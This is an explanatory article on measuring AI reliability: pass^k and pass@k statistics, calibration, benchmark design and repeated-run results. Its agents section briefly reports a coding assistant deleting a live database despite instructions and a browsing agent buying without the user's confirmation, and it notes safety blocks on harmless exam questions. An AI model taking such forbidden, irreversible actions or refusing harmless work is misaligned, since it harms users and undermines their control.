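# Correctness and Reliability as Measures of AI Systems

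## What accuracy, reliability and calibration mean

An AI system's accuracy is the share of its answers or attempted tasks that are correct on a given set of inputs. Its reliability is its ability to perform as required, without failure, over a stated period or number of uses and under stated conditions. Developers mostly publish accuracy because they can measure it by running the system once through a set of test questions. People who deploy a system usually need to know its reliability. For example, a shop that uses a chatbot to handle refund requests wants to know how often it will get refunds wrong next month with the shop's own customers.

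Researchers disagree about how far an accuracy figure can support a claim of that kind, and some of the disagreement is about words.

### The two definitions

*Reliability in Machine Learning*, by the philosophers Grote, Genin and Sullivan, explains how machine-learning theory defines accuracy for programs that label things, such as spam filters. The theory assumes that emails and their correct labels are drawn at random from a probability distribution. A filter's accuracy is the probability that it correctly labels an email drawn from that distribution. Testers can't observe this probability directly, so they estimate it from the filter's success rate on a sample. The estimate is sound if the sample comes from the same distribution as future emails and the developers did not use it to choose the filter. If developers tune a system on its own test questions, the estimate will be too high.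 When the inputs in use differ from those in the test, which engineers call distribution shift, the standard theory offers no guarantee that the estimate is sound.

A chatbot's output often has no label to compare it with, so a person, a fixed rule or another model has to judge it. This grader, which reliability engineers call the oracle, can be wrong.

The engineering definition of reliability comes from standards for dependable equipment, and applying it requires specifying the required service, what counts as a failure, the exposure and the conditions. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that a reliability claim about a language model means little until these are specified. For the refund chatbot, the required service might be the correct refund under the shop's policy, and a failure might be a wrong amount or a refund to the wrong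 person. The exposure might be the next 10,000 conversations. The conditions would include the current version of the model, a working payment system and the shop's usual mix of customers.

A system with many known errors can be more reliable than one with few, depending on what users do with it. Zhao cites a 1984 study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running. Removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

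Accuracy equals reliability over a single use, the probability that the next request succeeds, when the test inputs have the same mix as the requests in use (engineers call that mix the operational profile) and the grader makes no mistakes. High accuracy does not ensure reliability over many requests. A system that gets 99% of independent requests right has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 of them without a failure.

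Other fields use "reliability" differently. In psychometrics, a reliable test gives the same person much the same score each time, whether or not it measures the right thing. In weather forecasting, reliability means that rain falls on about 70% of the days for which the forecaster gave a 70% chance. In epistemology, a reliable way of forming beliefs produces a high share of true ones. Someone used to the epistemological sense will find it odd to call an accurate system unreliable, but someone trained in psychometrics will not.

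Researchers also disagree about whether the engineering sense of reliability fits AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by calling tools such as databases and web browsers. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, think it does not transfer directly. An agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route, so "failure" is ambiguous. Its users may ask for almost anything, and the software around it keeps changing. They propose twelve measures of behaviour as a working substitute. Zhao accepts all of these difficulties but would address them through more careful modelling and keep the engineering definition. Zhao's approach suits a company that knows its users and can record what they ask for. A laboratory comparing general-purpose models has no such record, so the substitute measures may be its best available option.

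### Repeated runs, altered conditions and confidence

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Two measures describe this. The earlier one, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. It suits programming, where a developer can run several candidate programs against a set of tests and keep one that works. A customer asking for a refund can't choose among several attempts. For such cases, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k") in *τ-bench*. It is the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed.

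To estimate pass^k or pass@k, testers run each task n times and count the successes, c. The estimate of pass^k for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the fraction of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of n. The estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). Testers then average the estimates over all tasks. For example, if a task has 8 successes in 10 runs, 28 of the 45 possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.62. Only one pair contains two failures, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.98. Squaring the success rate of 0.8 gives 0.64 for pass^2, but Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show that this shortcut gives estimates that are too high on average.

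Consistency is how often repeated runs of the same task under the same conditions give the same result. An agent that always fails is consistent, so consistency alone is of little use. Robustness is how well performance holds up when the wording, format, tools or surroundings change but the task does not. An agent that handles "cancel my subscription" but mishandles "end my plan" lacks robustness, even if it responds to each phrase the same way every time.

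Calibration is the agreement between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a system is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Rabanser and colleagues imagine a team whose coding assistant flags possible bugs, and whose software automatically blocks any change flagged with more than 85% confidence. If only 55% of the warnings given with 90% confidence are correct, the software blocks a lot of good work.

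Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Testers pair each right answer with each wrong one, and the score is the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. An assistant that gives every warning 70% confidence, and is right 70% of the time, has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so its user cannot tell which warnings to check. Abstention means declining to answer, such as by replying "I don't know", and it helps only to the extent that the system can pick out the questions it would get wrong.

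### Two agents that both score 60%

Suppose two agents attempt the same ten tasks many times, and both succeed on 60% of their attempts. The steady agent always solves the same six tasks and never solves the other four. The erratic agent has an independent 60% chance of success on every attempt at every task. Rabanser and colleagues use a similar pair to argue that a steady agent is far easier to manage.

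| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| pass^5 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| pass@5 | 0.60 | 0.99 |

The steady agent always succeeds on six tasks and always fails on four, so its pass^5, the chance of five successes in a row, is 0.6. The erratic agent's pass^5 is 0.6⁵, or about 0.08. The erratic agent scores higher on pass@5, because it almost always succeeds at least once in five tries, while the steady agent gains nothing from trying again. The erratic agent is therefore the better choice if the user has an easy and dependable way to check results.

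The two agents also differ in how informative their confidence can be. The steady agent could in principle report 100% confidence on the six tasks it always solves and 0% on the other four, which would be perfect calibration and perfect discrimination. If it abstained on those four, every answer it gave would be right. The erratic agent's best honest estimate before it starts is 60% for every task, which is well calibrated but useless for choosing between tasks. It could improve on that estimate only by using signs that appear during the run, such as an error message from a tool.

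If a user brings five tasks, each drawn at random from the ten with repeats allowed, either agent has a 60% chance of success on each draw and a 0.08 probability of completing all five. The agents differ on pass^5 only because that measure repeats a single task. A user with one recurring job will find that the steady agent either always succeeds or always fails, whereas a user with a varied stream of jobs may see no difference between the two agents. A statement of exposure that gives only the number of uses doesn't show whether those uses repeat one task or vary.

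Real agents fall between these extremes. *Bank-World* (2026), a test built on banking work, reports eight attempts at each of 25 tasks. In one setting, a Gemini model succeeded at least once on 19 tasks and all eight times on none, while a Claude Opus model succeeded at least once on 17 and all eight times on six. The Gemini model therefore ranks higher on pass@8, and the Claude Opus model ranks higher on pass^8. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which covers multi-stage data analysis, GPT-6 Astra came close to the steady agent on one group of tasks. Its pass^3 and pass@3 were equal, so it solved each task on all three attempts or on none. On another group, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero, and the same failures recurred across attempts.

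### The limits that accuracy sets on pass^k

The two agents are at opposite ends of a range. Let p be an agent's probability of success on a particular task. The agent's accuracy, a, is the average of p over all tasks. If runs are independent, the chance of k successes in a row on a task is p^k, and the benchmark's pass^k is the average of p^k over all tasks.

This average cannot exceed a. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so p^k is never larger than p, and the two are equal (for k of 2 or more) only when p is exactly 0 or 1. The maximum therefore belongs to the agent that always solves the same tasks. The average also cannot fall below a^k. Raising a number to the power k is a convex operation, meaning that its graph bends upwards, and for such operations the average of the results is at least the result of the average. Equality holds when p is the same on every task. So

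a^k ≤ pass^k ≤ a.

With an accuracy of 0.9 and ten runs, pass^10 can be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.9. This range shrinks to zero as the accuracy a approaches 1. For k runs, the minimum a^k is then roughly 1 − k(1 − a), so the range is about (k − 1)(1 − a) wide.

| Accuracy a | Runs k | Minimum of pass^k | Maximum of pass^k | Width | (k − 1)(1 − a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.349 | 0.900 | 0.551 | 0.900 |
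| 0.99 | 10 | 0.904 | 0.990 | 0.086 | 0.090 |
| 0.999 | 10 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.368 | 0.999 | 0.631 | 0.999 |

The approximation is good only while k(1 − a) is small, as the bottom row shows. At 99.9% accuracy, testing with ten repetitions adds almost no information, but testing with a thousand adds a great deal. Whether an accuracy is high enough to make repeated testing pointless therefore depends on how often users will repeat the task.

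Two sets of tasks with the same accuracy can differ in reliability if their success rates are spread differently. *The Retry Tax* (2026) compares a set in which half the tasks have a success rate of 0.9 and half have 0.1 with a set in which every task has a rate of 0.5. Accuracy is 0.5 in both. The chance that two attempts at a task both succeed (pass^2) is 0.41 for the mixed set and 0.25 for the uniform set, while the chance that at least one succeeds (pass@2) is 0.59 and 0.75. The value of pass^2 is exactly the square of accuracy plus the variance of success rates across tasks, so greater variance raises pass^2 and lowers pass@2 by the same amount.

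The minimum assumes that attempts are independent, and *Bank-World* notes that its own figures can be read as probabilities only if attempts at a task are independent and alike. An agent that failed on exactly one run in every ten would have an accuracy of 0.9 but a pass^10 of zero. The maximum does not need this assumption, because the chance of succeeding k times in a row cannot exceed the chance of succeeding once.

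Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Claude Opus 5 had an accuracy of 66.5% and a pass^20 of 47.5%. The Chinese model Kimi-K3 scored 57.4% and 17.6%, which put it about nine points behind in accuracy but thirty behind in pass^20. If either model had been equally likely to succeed at every task, its pass^20 would have been well under 0.1%, so neither was as erratic as it could have been with the same accuracy. Claude Opus 5 is closer to the steady agent and Kimi-K3 to the erratic one. Dividing pass^20 by accuracy shows that about 71% of Claude Opus 5's successful runs came from tasks it solved all 20 times, against 31% for Kimi-K3.

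An average score can hide unstable results on individual tasks. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), repeated runs changed the average score by at most 0.03 because improvements on some tasks offset setbacks on others. Only 12 of the 24 tasks that passed at least once passed every time.

These measurements are uncertain in two ways. Twenty successes in twenty runs do not prove that a task is safe, because an agent with a true success rate of 95% will succeed in all twenty more than a third of the time. And repeating the same tasks adds little information about tasks outside the test. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each and found an average success rate of 0.48, with a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of 0.073. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks would have given a standard error of 0.025, about a third of the true figure.

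### Three positions on what accuracy can support

Zhao argues that accuracy is insufficient because many benchmarks collect hard and unusual questions to expose weaknesses, so their scores reflect a mix of requests that no particular user sends. Rabanser and colleagues add that two systems can get the same score when one makes harmless formatting slips and the other deletes files. They also consider the objection that a sufficiently capable system would be reliable anyway and need no separate test. A system that is always right is consistent and can truthfully claim complete certainty, but they reply that current agents are far from always right on realistic work. The limits on pass^k support both sides, since consistency does follow from accuracy as errors vanish, but more slowly the more times a system is used. Even a perfect score doesn't establish robustness, because a system that answers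 every question correctly in one set of wordings may still fail on another.

A more optimistic view is that accuracy, calibration and abstention together cover most of what matters. For example, a system might answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. It reports 98% confidence on 700 questions, and gets 686 of them right, and 38% confidence on the other 300, and gets 114 right. If it abstains on those 300, users receive 14 wrong answers instead of 200, but a person must handle the 300 questions, including the 114 that the system would have got right. Rabanser and colleagues describe a practical version, in which an organisation accepts the most confident half of an agent's outputs and sends the rest to human reviewers.

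Handing low-confidence cases to a person works if the system's confidence separates its correct answers from its incorrect ones well and if someone is available to take those cases. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be a useful assistant to a person who reviews its work, but Rabanser and colleagues judge it unacceptable where its output takes effect without review. Calibration, like accuracy, is measured on a particular set of inputs, so it can also be lost under distribution shift.

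The remaining view is that reliability is only accuracy on the right inputs, with errors weighted by the harm they do. The expected harm from one use is the sum, over all possible requests x, of P(x) × f(x) × c(x), where P(x) is how often users send x, f(x) is the probability of failing on it and c(x) is the harm done by that failure. If c(x) is 1 for every request, the sum is the failure rate in use, or one minus accuracy on the real mix of requests. Zhao gives an unweighted formula like this for a simplified case. Grote and colleagues also begin by equating reliability with accuracy on the original distribution, but later argue that predictive accuracy leaves out how people combine a model's output with other evidence.

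Both kinds of weight can change a verdict. Zhao cites results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. A user whose work is 90% the easier kind and 10% the harder kind would see about 87% right, while a user with the opposite mix would see about 59%. The time needed to fix errors can also matter. Suppose two file-handling agents each fail on 20 tasks in 100. The first only misfiles folders, which take a minute each to correct, or 20 minutes in all. The second misfiles 17 folders and destroys three documents that take five hours each to rebuild, for a total of more than 15 hours.

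This position and the claim that accuracy is insufficient differ largely over what to call the result, since the frequencies and the weights for harm have to come from outside the test score. But they also differ in substance. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare catastrophe. A defender of weighted accuracy can give the catastrophe an enormous weight, but the total then depends on a failure rate too small for most tests to measure. Attackers are a further problem because, as Zhao points out, they choose their requests in response to the system's defences and so follow no fixed distribution. The formula also adds up harm one use at a time. If every failure does the same harm, it rates the steady and erratic agents equally, although an office could give a colleague the four tasks the steady agent always fails and would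 have no such remedy for the erratic one.

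## Easy questions asked many times

A person who asks a chatbot for a simple sum expects the right answer every time and has little reason to check it. Wrong answers to easy questions can therefore do more harm than their small effect on a test score suggests.

### Two earlier studies

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., 2024) compared 32 language models from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open BLOOM project. The models added numbers, unscrambled anagrams, answered questions about cities and science, and reformatted information such as timetables. Zhou and colleagues asked each question in 15 wordings and sorted about 4.2 million answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant (refusals, hedges and text that does not address the question). They also asked people how hard the questions looked, to compare the models'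 errors with human expectations.

Larger models and those with extra training to follow instructions got more answers right, and their answers depended less on how a question was worded. But GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, and no LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on the easiest ones. GPT-4 also almost stopped avoiding questions, but it often gave wrong answers where older models had given none. People whom Zhou and colleagues asked to check the outputs often accepted wrong answers as right.

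"Less reliable" in the title means that people cannot predict where errors will occur, since no level of difficulty was free of them. The result is more mixed under the engineering definition of reliability, because accuracy and robustness to wording both improved. Much of the older models' avoidance was unusable text, not an admission of ignorance, so users lost less than the drop in avoidance suggests. The study left out models that reason at length before answering. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures from newer systems, including OpenAI's o1-preview, but hand-picked examples cannot show how common the failures are.

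An apparent error on an easy question can also come from a flaw in the test. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked samples from fifteen older tests. Models already scored so well on many of these tests that developers blamed the remaining errors on bad answer keys. The researchers gave each question to several models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model missed. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed faulty questions, such as one about cattle that mentioned ten stalls and then twenty. They call the result a platinum benchmark, meaning a test on which a score of 100% is possible.

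Removing 27 of the 300 questions in SVAMP, a set of short arithmetic stories, and correcting three others reduced the average number of errors per model from 18.8 to 4.3. Similar revisions to GSM8K, a set of longer school problems, reduced it from 10.1 to 5.2. Bad questions therefore explained most of the apparent errors on SVAMP and about half of those on GSM8K. OpenAI's o1, the best performer overall, still missed two of 274 GSM8K questions and five of 195 questions about what a pronoun refers to. Some errors followed a pattern. When asked which of two events happened second, three models chose the first more than 85% of the time.

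More capable models generally made fewer of these errors, which supports the view that reliability follows from accuracy. But the samples are too small to show that any model is free of errors. A model with a true error rate of 3% has about a 5% chance of a perfect score on 100 questions. Both studies also scored only one answer to each wording, so they could not distinguish questions a model always gets wrong from those it gets wrong occasionally.

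### The design of Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (2026), from Google DeepMind and other parts of Google, has 544 short questions in 136 families. Each family has an original question and three variants that need the same skill, and 79 of the families use images. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues ran each question six times.

In one family, the images show words in coloured letters. The original question is about the colour of the second letter in each word. One variant shows a neon sign and is about the third letters, which are green, yellow, white, blue and blue. The other two are about the vowels in a phrase and the second consonants of words on a whiteboard. Each variant is therefore a separate question with its own answer, so a family score reflects accuracy across four similar tasks as well as consistency on each.

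Kelly and colleagues wanted questions that people find easy and that make a leading model look foolish when it fails. They kept an original only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts, and a variant only if at least one of seven models did. Four people then attempted each of the 315 remaining originals with pen and paper, but without calculators or web searches. Kelly and colleagues dropped 64 families because fewer than three of the four people solved the original. They removed another 115 after an audit for ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers and similar faults. They then cut one variant from each remaining family, leaving four questions in each.

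Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, graded each answer against a reference answer or a short list of criteria. Another model, Claude Fable 5.2, reviewed the answers marked wrong and judged that about 3% of them might be defensible. This review could not catch wrong answers that the grader had accepted. A single undetected faulty question would lower an otherwise perfect model's family score by 0.7 points, so even a few would matter at the top of the ranking.

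### From six runs to a family score

Kelly and colleagues use the counting estimates of pass@4 and pass^4 described earlier. Six runs of a question give 15 possible groups of four.

| Correct runs out of 6 | Accuracy | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0 |
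| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These estimates are right on average, even though a single failure lowers them sharply. If a model succeeds on a question with probability p and its runs are independent, any given group of four runs contains only successes with probability p⁴, so the average over all 15 groups also has an expected value of p⁴. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power instead gives too high an estimate on average. For a question with a true success rate of 0.9, this shortcut would average 0.723 over many six-run tests, compared with the correct value of 0.656.

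Kelly and colleagues calculate a family's score, called family pass^4, by multiplying the pass^4 estimates for its four questions. The product estimates the chance that all 16 attempts, four at each question, succeed. One failure in a family's 24 runs lowers its score from 1 to 0.33, and one failure on each of two questions lowers it to 0.11. Family pass@4, a matching measure, estimates the chance that at least one of the 16 attempts succeeds. Kelly and colleagues average both measures over the 136 families.

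### What the models got wrong

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, each at its highest available reasoning effort (a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before answering). The top five got between 96% and 98% of single attempts right. Their family pass^4 scores ranged from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The weakest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, scored 68.7% on single attempts and 18.6% on family pass^4.

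Family pass@4 was at least 98.5% for every model, and Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of ability. The measure is too lenient to fully support that conclusion. One success in 16 attempts at four different questions counts as a pass, so a model can get full marks without ever solving three of them. On individual questions, GPT-6.2 Astra's pass@4 was 97.9%, so it had almost no success on about one question in fifty. Its success on similar questions suggests that it has the general skill, but retrying would not have helped with those particular questions.

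Most of the wrong answers came from misreading images. A model that sorted them by cause attributed 73% to visual perception, including misjudged positions, directions or paths (31%) and miscounts (23%). A second model assigned the same cause in 84% of cases. In 40% of cases the answer was a near miss, such as a count that was off by one. The 73% is partly due to more than half of the exam's questions including an image, but scores by category show the same weakness. Gemini 4 Carbon's family pass^4 was 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks and 69.9% on vision.

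More reasoning helped much less with images than with symbols. At low effort, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 55.1% on the mathematical and symbolic families, 42 points below its score at high effort. On vision it scored 66.8% at low effort, only three points below its high-effort score. Some models showed no overall gain. Gemini 4 Neon's family pass^4 was 86.8% at low effort and 85.8% at its highest setting, a difference well within the margin of error.

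With more reasoning, the share of questions GPT-6.2 Astra answered correctly in all four tries (pass^4) rose from 90.7% to 97.5%. The share it answered correctly at least once in four tries (pass@4) stayed at 97.9%, so the extra reasoning removed nearly all of the variation between runs. Accuracy rose from 94.9% to 97.8%, so an ordinary test would have detected the improvement, but it would not have shown that almost all the remaining errors were on questions the model failed every time.

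People and models did worst on different kinds of questions. On the 315 candidate originals, people were least accurate on mathematical and symbolic questions (76%) and most accurate on vision (84%). On the final originals, the 18 models were most accurate on mathematical and symbolic questions (98%) and least accurate on vision (83%). Across 19 narrower categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. All the questions were written to make models fail, and the human and model figures come from different sets of questions. However, on the full set of 315, the five models used in the selection showed the same order as the 18 models.

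Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, found that questions people expect to be harder are usually harder for models too. The two results are compatible because Zhou and colleagues ranked questions within one kind of task, such as longer and shorter sums, while Kelly and colleagues compared different kinds of task. A user can reasonably expect a longer sum to be riskier than a shorter one, but counting the mugs in a photograph may not be safer than either.

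### How much the family score adds to accuracy

Requiring 16 successes turns small error rates into large ones, so a fall from 98% to 92% does not necessarily mean there is a new weakness. The table compares the measured family scores with two predictions. "Predicted from accuracy" is accuracy raised to the sixteenth power, which treats all 16 attempts as independent. "Predicted from pass^4" is pass^4 raised to the fourth power, which uses the measured consistency on each question and treats only the four questions as independent. Kelly and colleagues use the second prediction as their baseline.

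| Model | Accuracy (%) | pass^4 (%) | Family pass^4 (%) | Predicted from pass^4 (%) | Predicted from accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.5 | 92.4 | 90.4 | 70.1 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 95.8 | 86.9 | 84.2 | 64.5 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 95.6 | 85.8 | 83.5 | 59.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 94.9 | 83.4 | 81.1 | 59.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 93.8 | 80.5 | 77.4 | 48.7 |
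| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 91.5 | 73.7 | 70.1 | 33.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 87.8 | 63.0 | 59.4 | 22.9 |

The predictions from accuracy are much too low, because runs of the same question tend to succeed or fail together. The predictions from pass^4 come close. In the top 12 models, the measured family scores are only 1.9 to 7.8 points higher than these predictions, so a model that fails one question in a family is only slightly more likely than usual to fail the others. The difference had to be small for models near the top, since GPT-6.2 Astra's pass^4 limited its family score to between about 90% and 97.5%. But the correlation within families was also low, between 0.09 and 0.20, where 1 would mean that the questions in a family always pass or fail together.

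For the leading models, most of the gap comes from ordinary errors compounding. GPT-6.2 Astra almost never solved about 11 of the 544 questions (2%), and it fell short on about ten of the 136 families (7.6%). Nearly the same few questions make up a percentage about four times as large when results are counted by family, because each family contains four questions.

The pattern is different in weaker models. Claude Sonnet 5, from an earlier generation, had a pass^4 of 57.1%, which predicts a family score of about 11%, but its actual family score was 32.9%. Its failures clustered in particular families, as they would if it lacked particular skills. GPT-5.6 Luna was more accurate than Sonnet 5 (75.9% against 66.6%) but had a lower family score (28.6%). Each of these family scores has a margin of error of more than seven points, so Luna's lower score may be due to chance.

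Most of what the exam adds to an accuracy figure comes from running each question several times. On average across the 18 models, about half of the family shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six runs, and half from questions that it failed on only some runs. Running a model several times and taking the majority answer can remove occasional errors but not consistent ones. The family requirement adds less for the leading models, because pass^4 on single questions nearly determines their result.

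Grouping the questions into families did help locate the failures. In 83 of the 122 families that at least two models failed, one question accounted for at least half of the failed runs. For example, 15 of the 18 models failed one variant of a spatial puzzle, which accounted for 78 failed runs, while the other three questions in its family accounted for 11 in total. Checking one provider's model against another's would give a company little protection on a question like that. A shared failure can also indicate a faulty question, although this family had passed the manual audit.

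The scores also depend on what counts as a failure. Claude Opus 5.5's provider blocked 1.6% of its responses on safety grounds. Kelly and colleagues count these as failures because the questions are harmless. Counting them as successes would have raised the model's family score from 63.0% to 67.4%. Zhou and colleagues would have classed such refusals as avoidant answers, which are acceptable under their measure of prudence.

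### The same standard applied to people

Four people attempted each of the 136 final originals, and 494 of the 544 attempts were right. This accuracy of 90.8% is lower than that of each of the top 12 models on the whole exam. The comparison favours people, because the selection removed originals that people often failed and kept questions that models had failed. Before that selection, human accuracy was 80.3%.

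Kelly and colleagues did not have people repeat questions or attempt the variants, so the human family pass^4 is unknown. All four people succeeded on 86 of the 136 originals, or 63%. If people were as accurate on the variants as on the originals, at 90.8%, and every attempt were independent, all 16 attempts at a family would succeed only 21% of the time. If instead each person always succeeded or always failed on a given family, the figure would be 90.8%, the highest possible at that accuracy.

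The true human figure is probably in between. When listing the capital letters in a sentence, three of four people left out or added a letter, a slip they might not repeat. But three of four also named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened, and they might well do so every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4% is above even the most favourable human figure, though by less than its margin of error of 4.3 points.

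This weakens the suggestion that leading models lack a consistency that people have on elementary tasks. Kelly and colleagues partly answer this by keeping only the 86 families whose original question all four people had solved. The gap between family pass@4 and family pass^4 hardly changed, ranging from 7.0 to 80.6 points across models, compared with 7.6 to 80.1 before. So the models' failures do not come from questions that people also find hard. But four people each solving a question once is weak evidence that one person would solve it every time, since a question with a 90% success rate would be solved in all four attempts about two-thirds of the time.

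Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had failed, so the 2.2% error rate of GPT-6.2 Astra is not its error rate on easy questions in general. Suppose only one in twenty candidate questions survived this filter and GPT-6.2 Astra would have answered all the others correctly. Its error rate on all the candidates would then be about 0.1%. The filter used older models, and 16 of the 18 models on the main list came out after the questions were complete, so the selection is less unfair to any one of them. But the exam is still not a sample of what users ask, so it is better for comparing models than for drawing conclusions about failures in everyday use.

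### Reworded instructions

In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a related measure for instructions. They started from IFEval, a test of 541 instructions whose requirements a program can check, such as writing a blog post about sleep in at least 400 words. They added nine variants of each instruction. Three reword it, three add a compatible requirement, and three change a detail or the setting, for example by making the length "around 450 words". Their measure, reliable@10, is the share of the 541 groups in which a model satisfies the checked requirements of all ten instructions. The models answered each instruction once, always picking the most likely next word to limit the role of chance.

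The measure therefore tests robustness rather than consistency. Across 46 models, scores on this measure were much lower than IFEval accuracy. GPT-5, the best of them, fell from 95.9% to 78.4%. Dong and colleagues also ran four models ten times on each of the original instructions. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, had an accuracy of 92.1%, a pass^10 of 85.6% and a reliable@10 of 71.0%, so ten related requests were harder for it than ten repeats of one request.

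The fall is partly due to harder instructions. Writing around 450 words is harder than writing at least 400, and an extra requirement takes some effort even when it conflicts with nothing. The groups that contain only the original and three rewordings are a cleaner test of robustness. GPT-5 scored 90.4% on those groups, about five points below its accuracy.

If GPT-5's failures were independent, its accuracy would imply success on all ten instructions in a group 66% of the time, or less if the added instructions are harder than the originals. The measured rate was 78.4%, so failures cluster in particular groups. As on Google's exam, more accurate models mostly rank higher on reliable@10, but there are exceptions. Google's Gemma 3 27B was less accurate than Alibaba's Qwen3-8B (84.3% against 87.6%) but scored higher on reliable@10 (61.6% against 58.8%).

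When Dong and colleagues had two Qwen models rate their chances of following each instruction beforehand, the ratings separated successes from failures barely better than chance, with discrimination scores of 0.55 and 0.52. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity reached 0.76. Checking the output worked much better. Qwen3-4B, a small model with a reliable@10 of 52.5%, overtook Llama 3.3 70B's 71.0% when it could make three attempts at each instruction and a program picked one that met the requirements. This works for word counts and formats because a short program can check them, but Dong and colleagues warn that it may be hard to extend to tasks without such a check.

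## Agents repeating the same task

An agent may act on a mistake before anyone sees it, whereas a user can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer. Rabanser and colleagues cite three failures as evidence that success rates on standard tests leave out much of what matters in use. In 2025, Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay damages because its chatbot had promised a customer a refund that the airline's policy ruled out.

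### Twelve measures in four groups

Their alternative draws on how engineers and regulators judge aircraft, nuclear plants, railways and industrial machinery. Four concerns recur across these fields: whether equipment behaves the same way each time, whether it copes with changed conditions, whether people can predict its failures, and how much harm those failures do. The twelve measures apply these concerns to agents. Each measure ranges from 0 to 1, with 1 the best. In the table, p̂ is the share of a task's runs that succeed.

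| Group | Measure | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)² |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | 1 − average difference between two runs in how often they use each type of action |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 − average share of steps that must change to turn one run's sequence into another's |
| Consistency | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the typical variation in cost and time, as a fraction of the average |
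| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with faults ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy with altered data formats ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy with reworded instructions ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between confidence and success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success has the higher confidence |
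| Predictability | Brier score | 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 or 0 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks on which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm | 1 − average severity of the worst violation, over tasks that have one |

The consistency score is the average of the outcome, action and resource scores, where the action score is the mean of the two action measures. The robustness score is the average of its three ratios, and the predictability score is the Brier score alone. Overall reliability is the average of these three scores, so the outcome score, which measures whether an agent succeeds or fails repeatably, makes up only one-ninth of it.

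The safety score is 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score), where 1 − compliance is the chance of a violation and 1 − harm score is the average severity of violations. An agent that breaks a rule on 10% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.5, scores 0.95. Rabanser and colleagues keep this score out of the overall average so as not to hide rare catastrophes, but the score is itself an average and can also hide them. An agent that commits a minor violation (severity 0.25) on 4% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits the most severe kind (severity 1) on 1% of tasks.

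### How the tests worked

The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. The first set is 165 questions from GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants. The questions require web browsing, reading files or running code, and each has one short correct answer. People typically get more than 90% of GAIA's questions right. The second set comes from τ-bench, the test for which Yao and colleagues devised pass^k. The agent plays an airline's customer service representative, talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. It succeeds if the database ends up in the right state.

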